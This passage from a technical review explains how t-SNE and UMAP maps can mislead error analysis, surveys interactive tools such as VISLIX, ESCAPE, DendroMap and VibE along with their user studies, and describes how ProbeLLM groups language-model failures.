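and the score of a clustering is the average over all instances. It is 1 for perfectly tight clusters, near 0 when members are about as far from each other as from the neighbouring cluster, and negative when instances are closer to another cluster than to their own.

Bergam and colleagues show that for any clustered dataset and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They also construct a plot with a perfect score of 1 that could have come from data with any score above 0.

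The reason is that adding a constant to all the squared distances leaves the plot unchanged. Suppose that any two instances in the same cluster are at a distance of 1, and any two in different clusters at a distance of 3. Then a = 1 and b = 3, and the score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44 and the score drops to 0.04:

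| Added to every squared distance | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 100.005 | 100.045 | 0.0004 |

All three datasets have the same t-SNE plot. In the formula for p(j|i), adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The relative weights of two neighbours therefore depend only on the difference between their squared distances, which is 8 in every row. If 2σᵢ² is 4, a neighbour from the same cluster has e² (about 7.4) times the weight of one from the other cluster, whether the distances are 1 and 3 or 100.005 and 100.045.

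Something similar happens in real embeddings. A vector of several hundred numbers can contain a lot of independent variation that is peculiar to its own instance. If each vector does, this variation adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew samples from two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plots still looked the same. They also built an "impostor" of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, with far weaker separation but a plot that is very hard to tell from the original.

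Suppose the two clusters are buses by night and buses by day. In the first row of the table, a night bus is three times as far from a day bus as from another night bus, and in the second it is only 4% farther. In both cases, the plot correctly shows that the nearest neighbours of a night bus are other night buses. It doesn't show whether the difference between the groups is large or slight compared with the variety inside each group. In the second case, someone who opens the images may struggle to see what each cluster has in common.

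Nearly identical data can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE drew strikingly different plots depending on the changes. They prove that suitable changes this small or smaller can make equidistant points yield any plot that t-SNE can produce.

Adding a single point can make clusters disappear from a t-SNE map. In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two islands. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the islands disappeared. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from the mean to a typical point is only about half the squared distance between two typical points, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Much of the weight that had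 pulled points in the same cluster together shifted to the new point. A PCA plot of the same data hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point.

Bergam and colleagues placed that point deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary test set contains one like it. They also repeated the attack on 2,225 embedded BBC news articles, and adding 220 artificial points halved the plot's silhouette score with respect to the articles' topics. A developer who adds some instances to a test set and redraws the map could therefore see different islands, even though the model and the other instances haven't changed.

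### Reading an error map, feature by feature

t-SNE and UMAP hardly constrain the distances between instances that aren't neighbours, so the distance between two islands on a map is not evidence of how closely they are related. If the map of the vehicle photographs has an island of night scenes next to one of underground car parks, with foggy scenes on the far side, the developer can't conclude from this layout that the classifier has one problem with darkness and a separate one with fog. A gap can also appear where the data are continuous. De Bodt and colleagues point out that on maps of human genomes, a child of parents from two continents may land inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. Similarly, photographs taken at dusk could end up in either the day island or the night island. The map would then show a sharp boundary even if the error rate rises gradually as the light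 fades.

The size of an island is also a poor guide to how varied its members are. Because t-SNE fits σᵢ to the local spacing, a group whose members are ten times farther apart gets a σᵢ ten times as large, and the affinities within the group are the same. Fifty nearly identical frames from one dashcam video can therefore take up about as much of the map as fifty night photographs from different cities. If the classifier gets all fifty frames wrong, a developer may mistake the large red island for a broad weakness, even though the frames all show one scene.

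The same adjustment distorts density, so a tightly packed group of dots on the map isn't necessarily more alike than a thinly scattered one. Two variants of the algorithms, den-SNE and densMAP, make density on the map reflect density in the data, but a developer has to choose them deliberately.

Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how extreme an outlier can appear in a t-SNE plot. They measure this by the width of the empty gap between the outlier and all other points, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data. The ratio can be arbitrarily large in the original data, but in a t-SNE plot of a large dataset it can't exceed about 3.3, whatever the input, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. This is because an instance's neighbour weights p(j|i) must add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE treats some instances as its neighbours and pulls it towards them.

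They tested this on 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside clusters. So a corrupted photograph, or the only tram in a set of buses, may go unnoticed at the edge of an ordinary cluster. To find such cases, a developer would do better to list the instances whose nearest neighbours in the original embedding are farthest away.

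An island coloured red for errors is more informative, because the colour adds information that the position may not contain. The developer can count the dots and compute an error rate, which doesn't depend on how the map was drawn. Judging the rate by eye is risky, because if the software draws the errors last, they cover the correct instances underneath. The 600 daytime street photographs from the vehicle test, with 25 errors, could then look like a trouble spot although the classifier does better there than on average. De Bodt and colleagues recommend small transparent dots, drawn in random order, for crowded maps in general.

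How much can be learned from a red island depends on the embedding used to make the map. Buses that the classifier mistakes for lorries may form a red island beside the lorries on a map of its own last layer, even if those buses have nothing else in common, so the island may add nothing to the confusion matrix. On a map of CLIP's vectors, a red island means that errors are concentrated among images that CLIP, a separate model, represents as similar.

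Some red islands will also arise by chance. With an overall error rate of 8%, an island of ten images has a 4% chance of containing three or more errors even if the errors fall at random. A map with a hundred such islands would have about four with that many errors.

### How scientists misread projections

Misreadings of this kind are common in published research. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained projections. Of these papers, 65% compared several clusters with one another, and 48% gave a meaning to the axes, quadrants or other regions of the plot.

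Such readings can be legitimate for PCA, whose axes are combinations of the original measurements, but not for t-SNE or UMAP. In their review, Cashman and colleagues found papers that interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. In one, the researchers projected images of mouse brains with a neural network that can distort distances, then drew conclusions from how widely each group was scattered on the map. Other researchers used PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to that, or ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates instead of the original data. Many papers also omitted settings such as the perplexity, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried several and kept the most convincing picture. Cashman and colleagues describe these mistakes as common but don't count the papers that made each one.

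Cashman and colleagues were also surprised that the plots in their sample were most often used for confirmation, because textbooks treat a projection as a source of ideas for other methods to test. For example, one team measured honeys with an electronic sensor and took the visible separation of the dots as evidence that the sensor could identify the flower. A third use was to check that known groups separated on the map, then colour the same map by something new and look for relationships. Someone who colours an error map works in much the same way. Seeing buses and lorries form separate islands may give them confidence in the whole map, but it isn't evidence that a smaller red island within the buses is real.

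The review left out computer science, so it doesn't measure how often machine-learning engineers misread their maps. None of the 71 papers used the interactive tools that visualization researchers build, some of which warn about distortion. The viewer in *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020), for instance, shows the density around each dot in the original data and how well the map has preserved a selected group's neighbours.

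### Checks, and what they miss

One precaution is to find the clusters in the original embedding and use the map only to display them. De Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on two-dimensional coordinates, because an algorithm will pick up the distortions along with the structure. PlaneSpot does analyze two-dimensional coordinates and still found most planted weaknesses, so the rule isn't absolute. Clustering first can also mislead, because forcing continuous data into separate groups can, according to de Bodt and colleagues, distort them even more than a map does.

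Another check compares an instance's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the embedding. *Precision* is the share of its map neighbours that are also neighbours in the embedding, and *recall* is the share of its embedding neighbours that are also neighbours on the map. Suppose eight of a night photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding are among its twenty nearest on the map. Recall is then 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 8/20, or 40%. If the two lists have the same length, precision and recall are equal. The standard scores, *trustworthiness* for false neighbours and *continuity* for lost ones, can still differ because they penalise a mismatch more when the instance ranks further down the other list of neighbours.

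These scores are most useful for a single island. A map with a good average score can still have one badly distorted region, which may be the one that interests the developer. Even for a single island, there is no agreed score that makes a map good enough, because the best score a flat map of the data could reach is usually unknown. A more basic limitation follows from Bergam and colleagues' impostors. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the order of any point's neighbours, so a score based only on that order will be the same for the dataset with a silhouette score of 0.67 and the one with 0.04. To tell them apart, the developer has to calculate the silhouette score, or another distance-based measure, in the original embedding.

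Sometimes an expected island doesn't appear on the map. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) diagnoses this using the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before laying out the points. It redefines precision as the share of an instance's link weight that goes to instances with the same label, and recall as how many instances with that label it is linked to. If the night photographs are linked mainly to daytime ones, no layout of that graph is likely to bring them together. If they are linked mainly to each other and the map still scatters them, the layout is at fault. The method needs labels, so it can explain why a suspected group is missing but can't discover a group nobody suspected.

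Rerunning the projection with different random seeds shows which features of the map depend on the seed. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, did this with UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. Some maps barely changed between runs, while others changed a lot. On one artificial dataset, even the number of visible clusters varied. They align the maps and place each dot at its median position, which brought out that dataset's real clusters. They also draw an ellipse around each dot to show how far it moves between runs.

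A map can still be wrong when repeated runs give similar results. When Nylund and colleagues sampled points from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, UMAP produced nearly the same picture every time, with dense and sparse patches that the cloud didn't have. The maps were similar because every run fitted the same random irregularities in the sample. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run reduced the false patches without lowering the quality scores much. More noise, or using only part of the data in each run, made local neighbourhoods less accurate.

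Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, varied the sample, the noise and the outliers separately. A method that withstood one kind of change didn't necessarily withstand another. t-SNE scored well on the unchanged data, but some small changes altered its visible clusters. For failure modes, it matters most whether an island would reappear on a fresh set of test images. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes this kind of reproducibility as still poorly understood.

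### Are the maps worth using?

Some researchers think these maps do more harm than good. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, object even to exploratory use. They argue that an analyst can't know in advance which properties of the data a given map has preserved, so a striking feature may be an arbitrary distortion. They compare making such maps of cells to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

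Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that the critics had used the wrong measures. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances. But when they measured whether neighbours stayed together and whether known cell types remained distinct, they found that the maps, unlike the elephant, contained real biological information. The impostor datasets support both sides, because their plots misrepresent how separated the clusters are, but the data keep the original order of neighbours. Bergam and colleagues themselves say that ignoring a constant in the squared distances may be useful, because it filters out noise that would otherwise hide the clusters.

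Maps have also led to discoveries. De Bodt and colleagues mention clusters of retracted papers that some of them noticed on a map of biomedical abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and wrong labels that showed up as odd shapes. They compare a map to a microscope and insist that any pattern needs an independent test. On this view, a red island of night photographs is a good reason to run such a test but can't replace it.

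A developer can rule out a false pattern in the map by testing it on one round of new images, but such tests don't uncover weaknesses that are missing from the map. In 2021, Yang, Chen and Corander presented real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. If a failure mode is scattered across the map or is part of a larger island, nobody will form a hypothesis about it to test. A developer can reduce this risk by drawing several maps with different methods and settings, and by inspecting clusters that an algorithm found in the original embedding.

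## How do analysts use the interactive tools, and what have they found?

Interactive tools put the clusters, the map and the images on one screen, so an analyst can look through a group of errors and try out an explanation for them. The tools differ mainly in what the analyst can do next, such as redrawing the group, comparing it with another or searching for similar images. Most published findings come from case studies with a handful of engineers, and only a few teams have run controlled comparisons.

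### From 395 errors to 13 slices

VISLIX, from 2025, covers nearly every step from raw errors to a retrained model. Yan and colleagues built it for object detectors and tried it on four, for cars, people, dogs and chairs, all using a 2015 design called Fast R-CNN. They trained each detector on 60% of the photographs that contained its object and ran it on the other 40%. The car detector made 752 correct detections and 186 false ones, and it missed 209 cars. A box that fits a car badly can count as both a false detection and a missed car.

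VISLIX clusters only the 395 errors. For each error, it crops the box and an area twice that size from the photograph, because the surroundings often help explain the mistake. One false detection covers three barrels, and only the wider crop shows that they are in the sidecar of a motorcycle. An image network called BLIP-2 turns the crops into vectors, and VISLIX joins the vector for the box to the vector for its surroundings. Two cars in the same photograph therefore get different vectors, whereas a method that embeds whole photographs would give both cars the same one.

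UMAP then reduces each vector to 10 numbers, and an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense regions of errors. Unlike the Gaussian mixtures in PlaneSpot and Domino, HDBSCAN leaves out isolated errors as noise. This is useful for finding recurring failures, but a weakness with only three or four examples in the test set may also be treated as noise. Yan and colleagues tried reducing the vectors to between 2 and 10 dimensions and saw no significant difference in the slices. They used the silhouette score to set the remaining parameters. The car detector's errors formed 13 slices.

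VISLIX then adds correct detections to each slice to estimate how often the detector fails there. It averages the distance from each error to the nearest other error in the slice, and adds every correct detection that lies closer than that average to at least one of the errors. This lets it calculate the slice's precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and recall (the share of real cars that the detector found).

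The rule probably makes slices look worse than they are. Suppose the correct detections lie among the errors in the same pattern as the errors themselves. The distance from a correct detection to the nearest error then varies just as the distance between neighbouring errors does, so only about half of the correct detections will be within the average distance. For example, a slice with 14 false detections, 6 missed cars and 20 correct detections has a precision of 20/34, or 59%, and a recall of 20/26, or 77%. If the rule adds only 10 of the 20 correct detections, VISLIX will report 42% and 63%. An analyst might still use such figures to rank slices, but they aren't comparable with the car detector's overall precision of 80%.

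The last automatic step describes each slice in words. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, answers a fixed set of questions about every error, including questions about the weather, the lighting and anything that blocks the view. GPT-3.5 then generates up to ten follow-up questions for LLaVA and writes the most likely cause of the error. It summarises these explanations for the whole slice using another prompt. GPT-3.5 receives text about the scene and the box, but not the photograph or any information about the detector's inner workings, so the cause it gives is a guess.

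VISLIX bases its summary on only the most typical texts, up to 80% of the slice, to keep out odd cases. In one slice of 23 false detections, most showed buses and a few showed trucks. The summary mentions only the buses, so an analyst who doesn't open the images won't learn about the trucks.

### What six engineers did with VISLIX

Six engineers and researchers who had worked on driver-assistance systems tried the tool. After a ten-minute tutorial, each spent half an hour exploring two of the detectors while thinking aloud. They found that the car detector's errors included slices of buses, motorcycles, airports and car exhibitions with open bonnets. In the airport images, the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars. Its precision on the motorcycle slice was 12%. The dog detector mistook sheep and cows for dogs, and the chair detector often missed chairs with an unusual design.

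Some of the apparent weaknesses were faults in the labels. In the airport slice, one engineer saw cars that the detector had found but the human labeller had missed. Another found trucks labelled "car" among the bus errors, and a third suspected that many couches were counted as false detections of chairs because the labels were inconsistent. To fix these errors, the team has to correct the labels, because more training pictures with the same faults won't help.

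The engineers could also create slices themselves, for instance by selecting an area of the map. On the map of the person detector, one of them noticed a dense patch that HDBSCAN had not turned into a slice. It contained people with horses, and precision there was 32%. The engineer could see from the images what they had in common, and so didn't have to trust the distances on the UMAP map. Yan and colleagues first drew the map with smooth shading, but dropped the shading because it coloured areas that contained no errors, which an analyst might then have selected.

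An analyst can also type a description, but this kind of search can easily confirm a false suspicion, because VISLIX compares the query with texts that GPT-3.5 wrote only for errors. One engineer suspected that snow was a problem, searched for cars in snow, and adjusted the similarity threshold until the slice held 5 false detections and 8 missed cars. VISLIX reported a precision of 38% and a recall of 27%. Those figures imply that the calculation included only three correct detections, which were there because they lay close to the errors. If the detector found dozens of other cars in snow, they weren't counted. A search for cars in sunshine would also have started only from errors.

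Each engineer rated the written descriptions for the two detectors they had not explored. They agreed that the description was correct in 65% of cases, disagreed in 14% and were neutral in the rest. These ratings measure whether a description seems right to an expert who looks at the images. Two engineers complained that the descriptions could be superficial. Some descriptions were probably also wrong. According to the summary for one slice of the dog detector, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, it had found only part of a dog that lay among them. Most of the texts on single errors described this correctly, and GPT-3.5 introduced the mistake when it combined them.

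The choice of vectors also affects what an analyst finds. Yan and colleagues used a classifier of land birds and water birds to compare VISLIX with AttributionScanner, which gives more weight to the parts of an image that the model relies on. AttributionScanner produced seven slices with an accuracy below 70%, six of them land birds in front of water. VISLIX produced five, mostly of particular species, such as mallards that the classifier misclassified as land birds. The two sets hardly overlapped, so an analyst using only one tool would have missed most of what the other showed.

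### Did retraining on the slices help?

The engineers saved eight slices of the person detector's errors, including the one with horses. Yan and colleagues then looked for training photographs that resembled these slices, either by comparing image vectors or by matching photographs to the written descriptions. They trained the detector for one more epoch (a pass through the data) on each selection and, for comparison, on the original training set. The last column shows how many of 16 scores, a precision and a recall for each slice, fell below their starting value.

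| Extra epoch on | Mean average precision | Slice scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 75.4% | – |
| Original training set | 72.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Photographs similar to the slices' images | 78.8% | 1 of 16 |
| Photographs matching the slices' descriptions | 78.5% | 1 of 16 |

Training on the selected photographs clearly worked better than continuing the same training, but the gains were uneven. The photographs that matched the descriptions raised precision from 39% to 54% on one slice of indoor scenes, but only from 42% to 43% on the horse slice.

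It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the slices. An extra epoch on the original data lowered the score by nearly three points, so a gain of about three points is not much larger than the change a single round of training can cause. The experiment also lacked a comparison using an equal number of randomly chosen photographs, which would show whether the choice of slices mattered. Yan and colleagues scored the retrained detectors on the same photographs in which the engineers had found the slices. The engineers chose those slices because the original detector did badly on them, so a retrained detector with slightly different errors would tend to do better on them even if it had learned nothing about horses or indoor scenes.

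### Comparing two models

Manifold, an earlier tool from 2018, lets an analyst use one model to find the faults of another. It plots every instance by two models' confidence in a given class, with one model on each axis. The sign of each coordinate shows whether that model chose the class. If the class is "lorry", the lower right quadrant contains the images that the first model called lorries and the second did not. A point's position depends only on the two models' outputs, so it doesn't show what the image looks like.

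In its main case study, *Manifold* describes a data scientist who had trained 12 classifiers to tell whether Poe, Lovecraft or Mary Shelley wrote a passage. The two best were a neural network and a much simpler model based on word counts. She selected the passages that the network had confidently misattributed to Lovecraft but the simpler model had not. Most were by Poe, and their most frequent word was "old", which is also common in Lovecraft. She concluded that the word might mislead the network and that she could remove it or give it less weight, and the case study ends there. To support her conclusion, she would at least have to show that "old" is rarer in the Poe passages that the network got right.

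A second case study did lead to a new model. Two models that predicted demand for rental bikes made errors that varied with the hour, temperature and wind speed. The analyst turned these patterns into new input features, and the error fell from 0.357 to 0.341 on a logarithmic scale. But the new model also combined earlier ones, which often reduces errors by itself.

Manifold's developers decided against clustering the instances automatically because users struggled to see why certain points belonged together, and features built from small clusters tended to fit the training data too closely.

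### From the confusion matrix to the images

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) connects a confusion matrix to a UMAP map. The analyst picks two classes in the matrix, such as cats and dogs, and the map shows only those images, with confident errors in dark red. Clicking on an area opens four panels side by side: cats classified as cats, cats classified as dogs, dogs classified as dogs, and dogs classified as cats. The analyst can cut the images into segments, collect those that show a feature such as grass, and measure whether grass is associated with dogs in the training data.

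Seeing errors next to correct outputs can change an analyst's hypothesis about why a model fails. In one worked scenario, the correctly classified birds had forest behind them, while many of the birds misclassified as aeroplanes were behind fences or in cages. Straight lines, rather than birds in general, seemed to cause the errors. In another scenario, an expert suspected that a model associated cages with cats. The images most strongly related to "cage" included tiles, leashes and rugs, so the model had apparently learned something about stripes and grids in general.

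### Zooming instead of scattering

In a scatterplot of 10,000 photographs, the pictures either overlap or become too small to see. *DendroMap* (Bertucci, Hamid and colleagues, 2022) replaces the scatterplot with a tree. Its algorithm starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. DendroMap draws the tree as nested rectangles sized by the number of images, so if a cluster of ten splits into six and four, the larger part gets 60% of the space. The screen first shows eight clusters, each with its size, its accuracy and a sample of its images. Clicking a cluster enlarges it and reveals its parts.

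With a hierarchy, the analyst doesn't have to settle on one number of clusters. In a scenario that Bertucci and colleagues wrote to illustrate the tool, an engineer looks for weaknesses in a classifier with 100 classes and opens the cluster with the lowest accuracy, about 58%. It contains mostly human faces, with women and girls in one part, men and boys in another, and many errors in both. The classifier can separate male from female faces but often confuses children with adults. In another scenario, accuracy falls as the pictures get more cluttered. One photograph shows people on a bench, one of whom wears sunglasses. The correct label is "sunglasses", and the model's answer, "park bench", is reasonable but counts as an error because the task allows only one label per picture.

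### Searching the successes as well as the failures

VibE, from 2025, lets an analyst type a phrase and retrieve the images whose CLIP vectors are closest to the phrase's. Unlike VISLIX, it searches all the test images, regardless of whether the model succeeded on them. It then compares the model's average error on the retrieved images with its average error on all images, and gives a confidence interval for each.

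*VibE* describes how an engineer used this on a model that compresses and reconstructs faces. The worst of 50 clusters was mostly pictures of one woman in headscarves of various colours. This might have meant only that the model did badly on one person, so the engineer searched all 19,867 test images for "headscarf, hat" and then for "glasses". Both groups had significantly higher errors than the test set as a whole, and in some images the model had turned a red hat into red hair. The searches give much better evidence of a general problem than the cluster does, but they use the same test set and depend on what CLIP retrieves. A search for "makeup" returned mostly women, and CLIP handles phrases such as "not wearing a hat" or "two bananas" poorly.

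In another case, the model had to draw household objects from new angles, and a cluster of containers had high errors. The engineer suspected that plant pots with holes were the cause. A search found 22 of them, seven in the cluster, and without those seven the cluster's error was no longer significantly above average. The engineer took this as a sign that the holes were responsible. But those seven had the highest errors in the cluster, so removing them would lower the average whether or not the holes mattered. Removing them also left fewer objects, which widens the confidence interval and makes a significant difference harder to find.

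In a third case, a detector did badly on fruit in markets, and the engineer again found a problem with the labels. Some had a box around each banana, while others had one box around the whole pile.

VibE also suggests hypotheses by having GPT-4 read captions of the ten worst and ten best images in a group and propose phrases that fit the worst ones better. The tool ranks these phrases by the chance that a random image from the worst ten is closer to the phrase than a random image from the best ten. Since it uses the same 20 images to propose and score a phrase, a phrase can score high just because it describes a chance feature of this small sample. Five of the six engineers in the case studies still drew hypotheses from the generated texts.

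### Rules and reports from users

An analyst who finds a cluster still has to decide what its members have in common. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for groups that already have an exact description, such as "night, and rain, and rear camera". It needs such features for every instance, so it works best on tables of data, and somebody has to tag photographs first. Because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly, Divisi searches only approximately. This makes it fast enough for an analyst to rank the groups differently, for instance by size instead of error rate, or to drop one condition and see whether the error rate stays high. A map shows which groups share members, so that the analyst doesn't report the same weakness more than once.

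All these tools search a test set, so they can only find failures that it contains. Deblinder, which Cabrera, Druck, Hong and Perer presented in 2021, starts instead from user reports that describe how or why a model failed. Developers group these reports into suspected weaknesses, then look for evidence that the weaknesses are systematic. The reports can point to kinds of input that nobody thought to test, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people mostly write them when something has gone wrong.

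### What the user studies measured

Most teams asked practitioners to try the tool and recorded what they did and said. Of those in the table, only DendroMap and ESCAPE had people use another tool for comparison.

| Tool | Participants | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISLIX (2025) | 6 engineers and researchers | None | Opinions, ratings of descriptions |
| VibE (2025) | 6 engineers | None | Way of working, opinions |
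| Divisi (2025) | 13 data scientists | None | Way of working, opinions |
| ESCAPE (2023) | 22 people with training in machine learning or statistics | Confusion matrix and list of images | Planted associations found, ratings |
| DendroMap (2022) | 20 students | t-SNE images on a grid | Time, quality of answers, ratings |
| Deblinder (2021) | 10 practitioners | None | Way of working, opinions |
| Manifold (2018) | 10 practitioners | None | Opinions |

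The studies without a comparison are useful for learning how people work, but they don't show that people find more weaknesses with a tool than without one. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the data scientists particularly valued rules containing a variable they hadn't expected to matter, and they often edited a rule to see what each condition contributed. Manifold's users liked comparing two models directly, but two of them were confused at first that a confidence could have a negative coordinate.

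Ahn and colleagues tested ESCAPE with associations they had created themselves, so they knew what there was to find. They removed pictures from a training set of cats and dogs so that, for example, grass appeared mostly with dogs and cages mostly with cats. Eleven people then looked for such associations with ESCAPE, and eleven others used a simpler tool that had only a confusion matrix and a list of images with the model's answers and confidence.

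| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

ESCAPE users found 22 of a possible 55 associations (40%), while users of the simpler tool found 8 (15%). ESCAPE's advantage was large for cages and grass, but the difference for people could easily be chance. Almost nobody found the two associations based on colour, which were also the weakest in the data. The simpler tool had no map and no way to group similar images, so we can't tell from the study which part of ESCAPE helped, or whether a plain UMAP map would have worked as well.

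Bertucci and colleagues compared DendroMap with a stronger competitor, a t-SNE map whose images they had moved onto a regular grid so that none overlapped. Each of the 20 students used both tools, on different pictures, and they were about equally fast with both. When the students sorted 40 classes into four groups, their groups covered 82% of the classes with DendroMap and 73% with the grid. The DendroMap groups also overlapped more, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level. When asked to find a wrong label, 15 students picked a reasonable candidate with DendroMap and 12 did with the grid.

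The clearest result was that the students preferred DendroMap, rating it higher on eight of ten questions, although only two of the differences were significant at the 5% level. They found it more helpful for detailed analysis and were more eager to use it again. Zooming may explain part of this preference, since the grid allowed only one level of zoom. None of the seven tasks required the students to find a group on which the model did badly. The closest task was to find groups with high accuracy, and the students did about equally well on it with both tools.

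AnchorViz, an earlier tool that Chen, Suh and colleagues presented in 2018, lets a user choose a few examples as anchors and places other items nearer to the anchors they resemble. An item is worth checking if the classifier labels it differently from the similar items around it. In their user study, people found more prediction errors this way than random sampling or uncertainty sampling did. Uncertainty sampling selects the items on which the model is least confident, so it tends to miss errors the model makes with high confidence. The study shows that people can find single errors efficiently, but not whether those errors belong to a recurring failure.

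### Which findings did anyone check?

Seven engineers interviewed before VibE was designed said they seldom tested a hypothesis about an error before acting on it, and often went straight to changing the model or the data. One reason was the effort involved; for example, an engineer spent one to two hours picking out images with a particular facial feature by hand. VibE's search makes a first check much easier, but its case studies applied the search to the same test set in which the engineers had found the problem.

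Ahn and colleagues tested some associations by intervening in the training data. They represented a concept such as grass by a vector c, the average of the vectors of grass segments, and removed it from the vector v of a training image by computing

v − (v·c / ‖c‖²) c,

which leaves no component in the direction of c. When they did this for the 200 images most strongly associated with grass, the accuracy of the deliberately skewed cat-and-dog classifier rose from 91.8% to 93.2%. The same treatment of 200 random images lowered it slightly, to 91.5%. The random images make this a better-controlled test than the retraining with VISLIX. On the original, unskewed pictures, the gain from removing grass was smaller, from 88.0% to 88.7%, and it took 400 images.

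Deblinder's developers collected additional data for the groups that practitioners had identified, and training on these data improved the model. This shows that the new examples were useful, but a model can improve even when the description of a group is partly wrong, as long as the new data include some useful examples. Only testing the model on new instances that fit the description, as Johnson and colleagues did, would show whether the description is right.

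## How are the failures of language models grouped?

Language models answer in free text, so two wrong answers to the same question can have little in common. A developer grouping these failures has to decide whether to group them by similar questions or by similar mistakes.

Take four failures of an imaginary assistant:

| | Medicine doses | Bank loans |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | A: multiplies 15 by 24 and gets 340 instead of 360 | B: works out 5% of 2,400 as 140 instead of 120 |
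| Misread question | C: gives the daily amount when asked for a single dose | D: gives the yearly payment when asked for the monthly one |

An embedding of the question alone will probably place A near C and B near D, because questions on the same topic share much of their vocabulary. Clustering then returns a "medicine" group and a "loans" group, each with one slip and one misreading. The developer might then train the model on more medical text, even though a calculator would have prevented A and B. It would not have helped with C and D.

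Grouping failures by topic is still useful for a model's users. They know the topic of a question before they ask it but can't know what mistake the model will make, so they can follow advice such as "don't rely on it for doses." Developers, however, need to know the kind of mistake to repair the model.

### Adding the mistake to the embedding

ProbeLLM, the 2026 system by Huang and colleagues, tries to group failures by how the model went wrong. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the tested model's answer differs from the correct one. ProbeLLM adds this description to the question and turns the combined text into a vector. HDBSCAN, the algorithm that VISLIX also uses, then groups the vectors.

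This brings A closer to B than to C only if the description counts enough. Suppose that the squared distance between two failures is the sum of a part for topic and a part for mistake. If a different topic adds 4 and a different mistake adds 1, A's squared distance is 1 from C and 4 from B, so the groups are still medicine and loans. They change only if a different mistake adds more than a different topic. PlaneSpot has a weight w that the user can raise to make errors count for more. ProbeLLM has no such weight because its embedding model receives everything as a single text. A long question with a one-sentence description of the error may well stay close to other questions on its topic.

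The published examples suggest that the groups still depend considerably on topic. One group contains database designs in which the model kept the author's name in the table of books despite also creating a separate table for authors. Another contains chains of 32-bit operations, where one wrong rotation or carry makes every later step wrong. A group of GPT-5.2's failures concerns hyperfine splitting, a narrow subject in spectroscopy. The descriptions of the database and 32-bit groups name a mechanism, but each covers only one subject. Huang and colleagues don't compare their groups with groups made from the questions alone, so their results don't show how much the added description changes the grouping.

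To describe a group, ProbeLLM selects a few failures near its centre, which should show the typical mistake. It also selects failures at the edge and pairs each with the nearest question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model reads all of these and writes the description. The correct answers are meant to keep the description from being too broad. If a group consists of slips in multiplying three-digit numbers, "fails at multiplication" fits every failure in it, but a nearby success on 12 × 14 shows that the tested model can multiply smaller numbers. The nearest success may differ from the failure in several ways, and then the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

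### A search that makes its own clusters

ProbeLLM writes most of the questions itself. It starts from five public benchmarks and extends them in two ways. Its "macro" search asks a language model for questions on topics unlike those it has already tried, and its "micro" search makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name. To decide which question to extend next, it looks for the highest value of

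p + β √(log N / n),

where p is the share of the question's earlier extensions that the model failed, n is the number of those extensions, N is the corresponding number for the question's parent in the search tree, and β is a constant. The first term favours questions that have led to failures, and the second favours questions that the search has rarely extended.

Micro search produces near copies of questions, which have similar vectors, so the search itself can create dense groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 groups averaging 60 members, while ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 groups averaging 13. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of finer and more varied failure modes, but some of the small groups may each consist of variants of one question.

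Models with higher error rates also had more groups, with a correlation of 0.86, and the paper treats the number of groups as a measure of how varied a model's failures are. But every model answered 500 questions, so a model that got more of them wrong gave HDBSCAN more points to cluster. That would tend to produce more groups even if the model's failures were no more varied.

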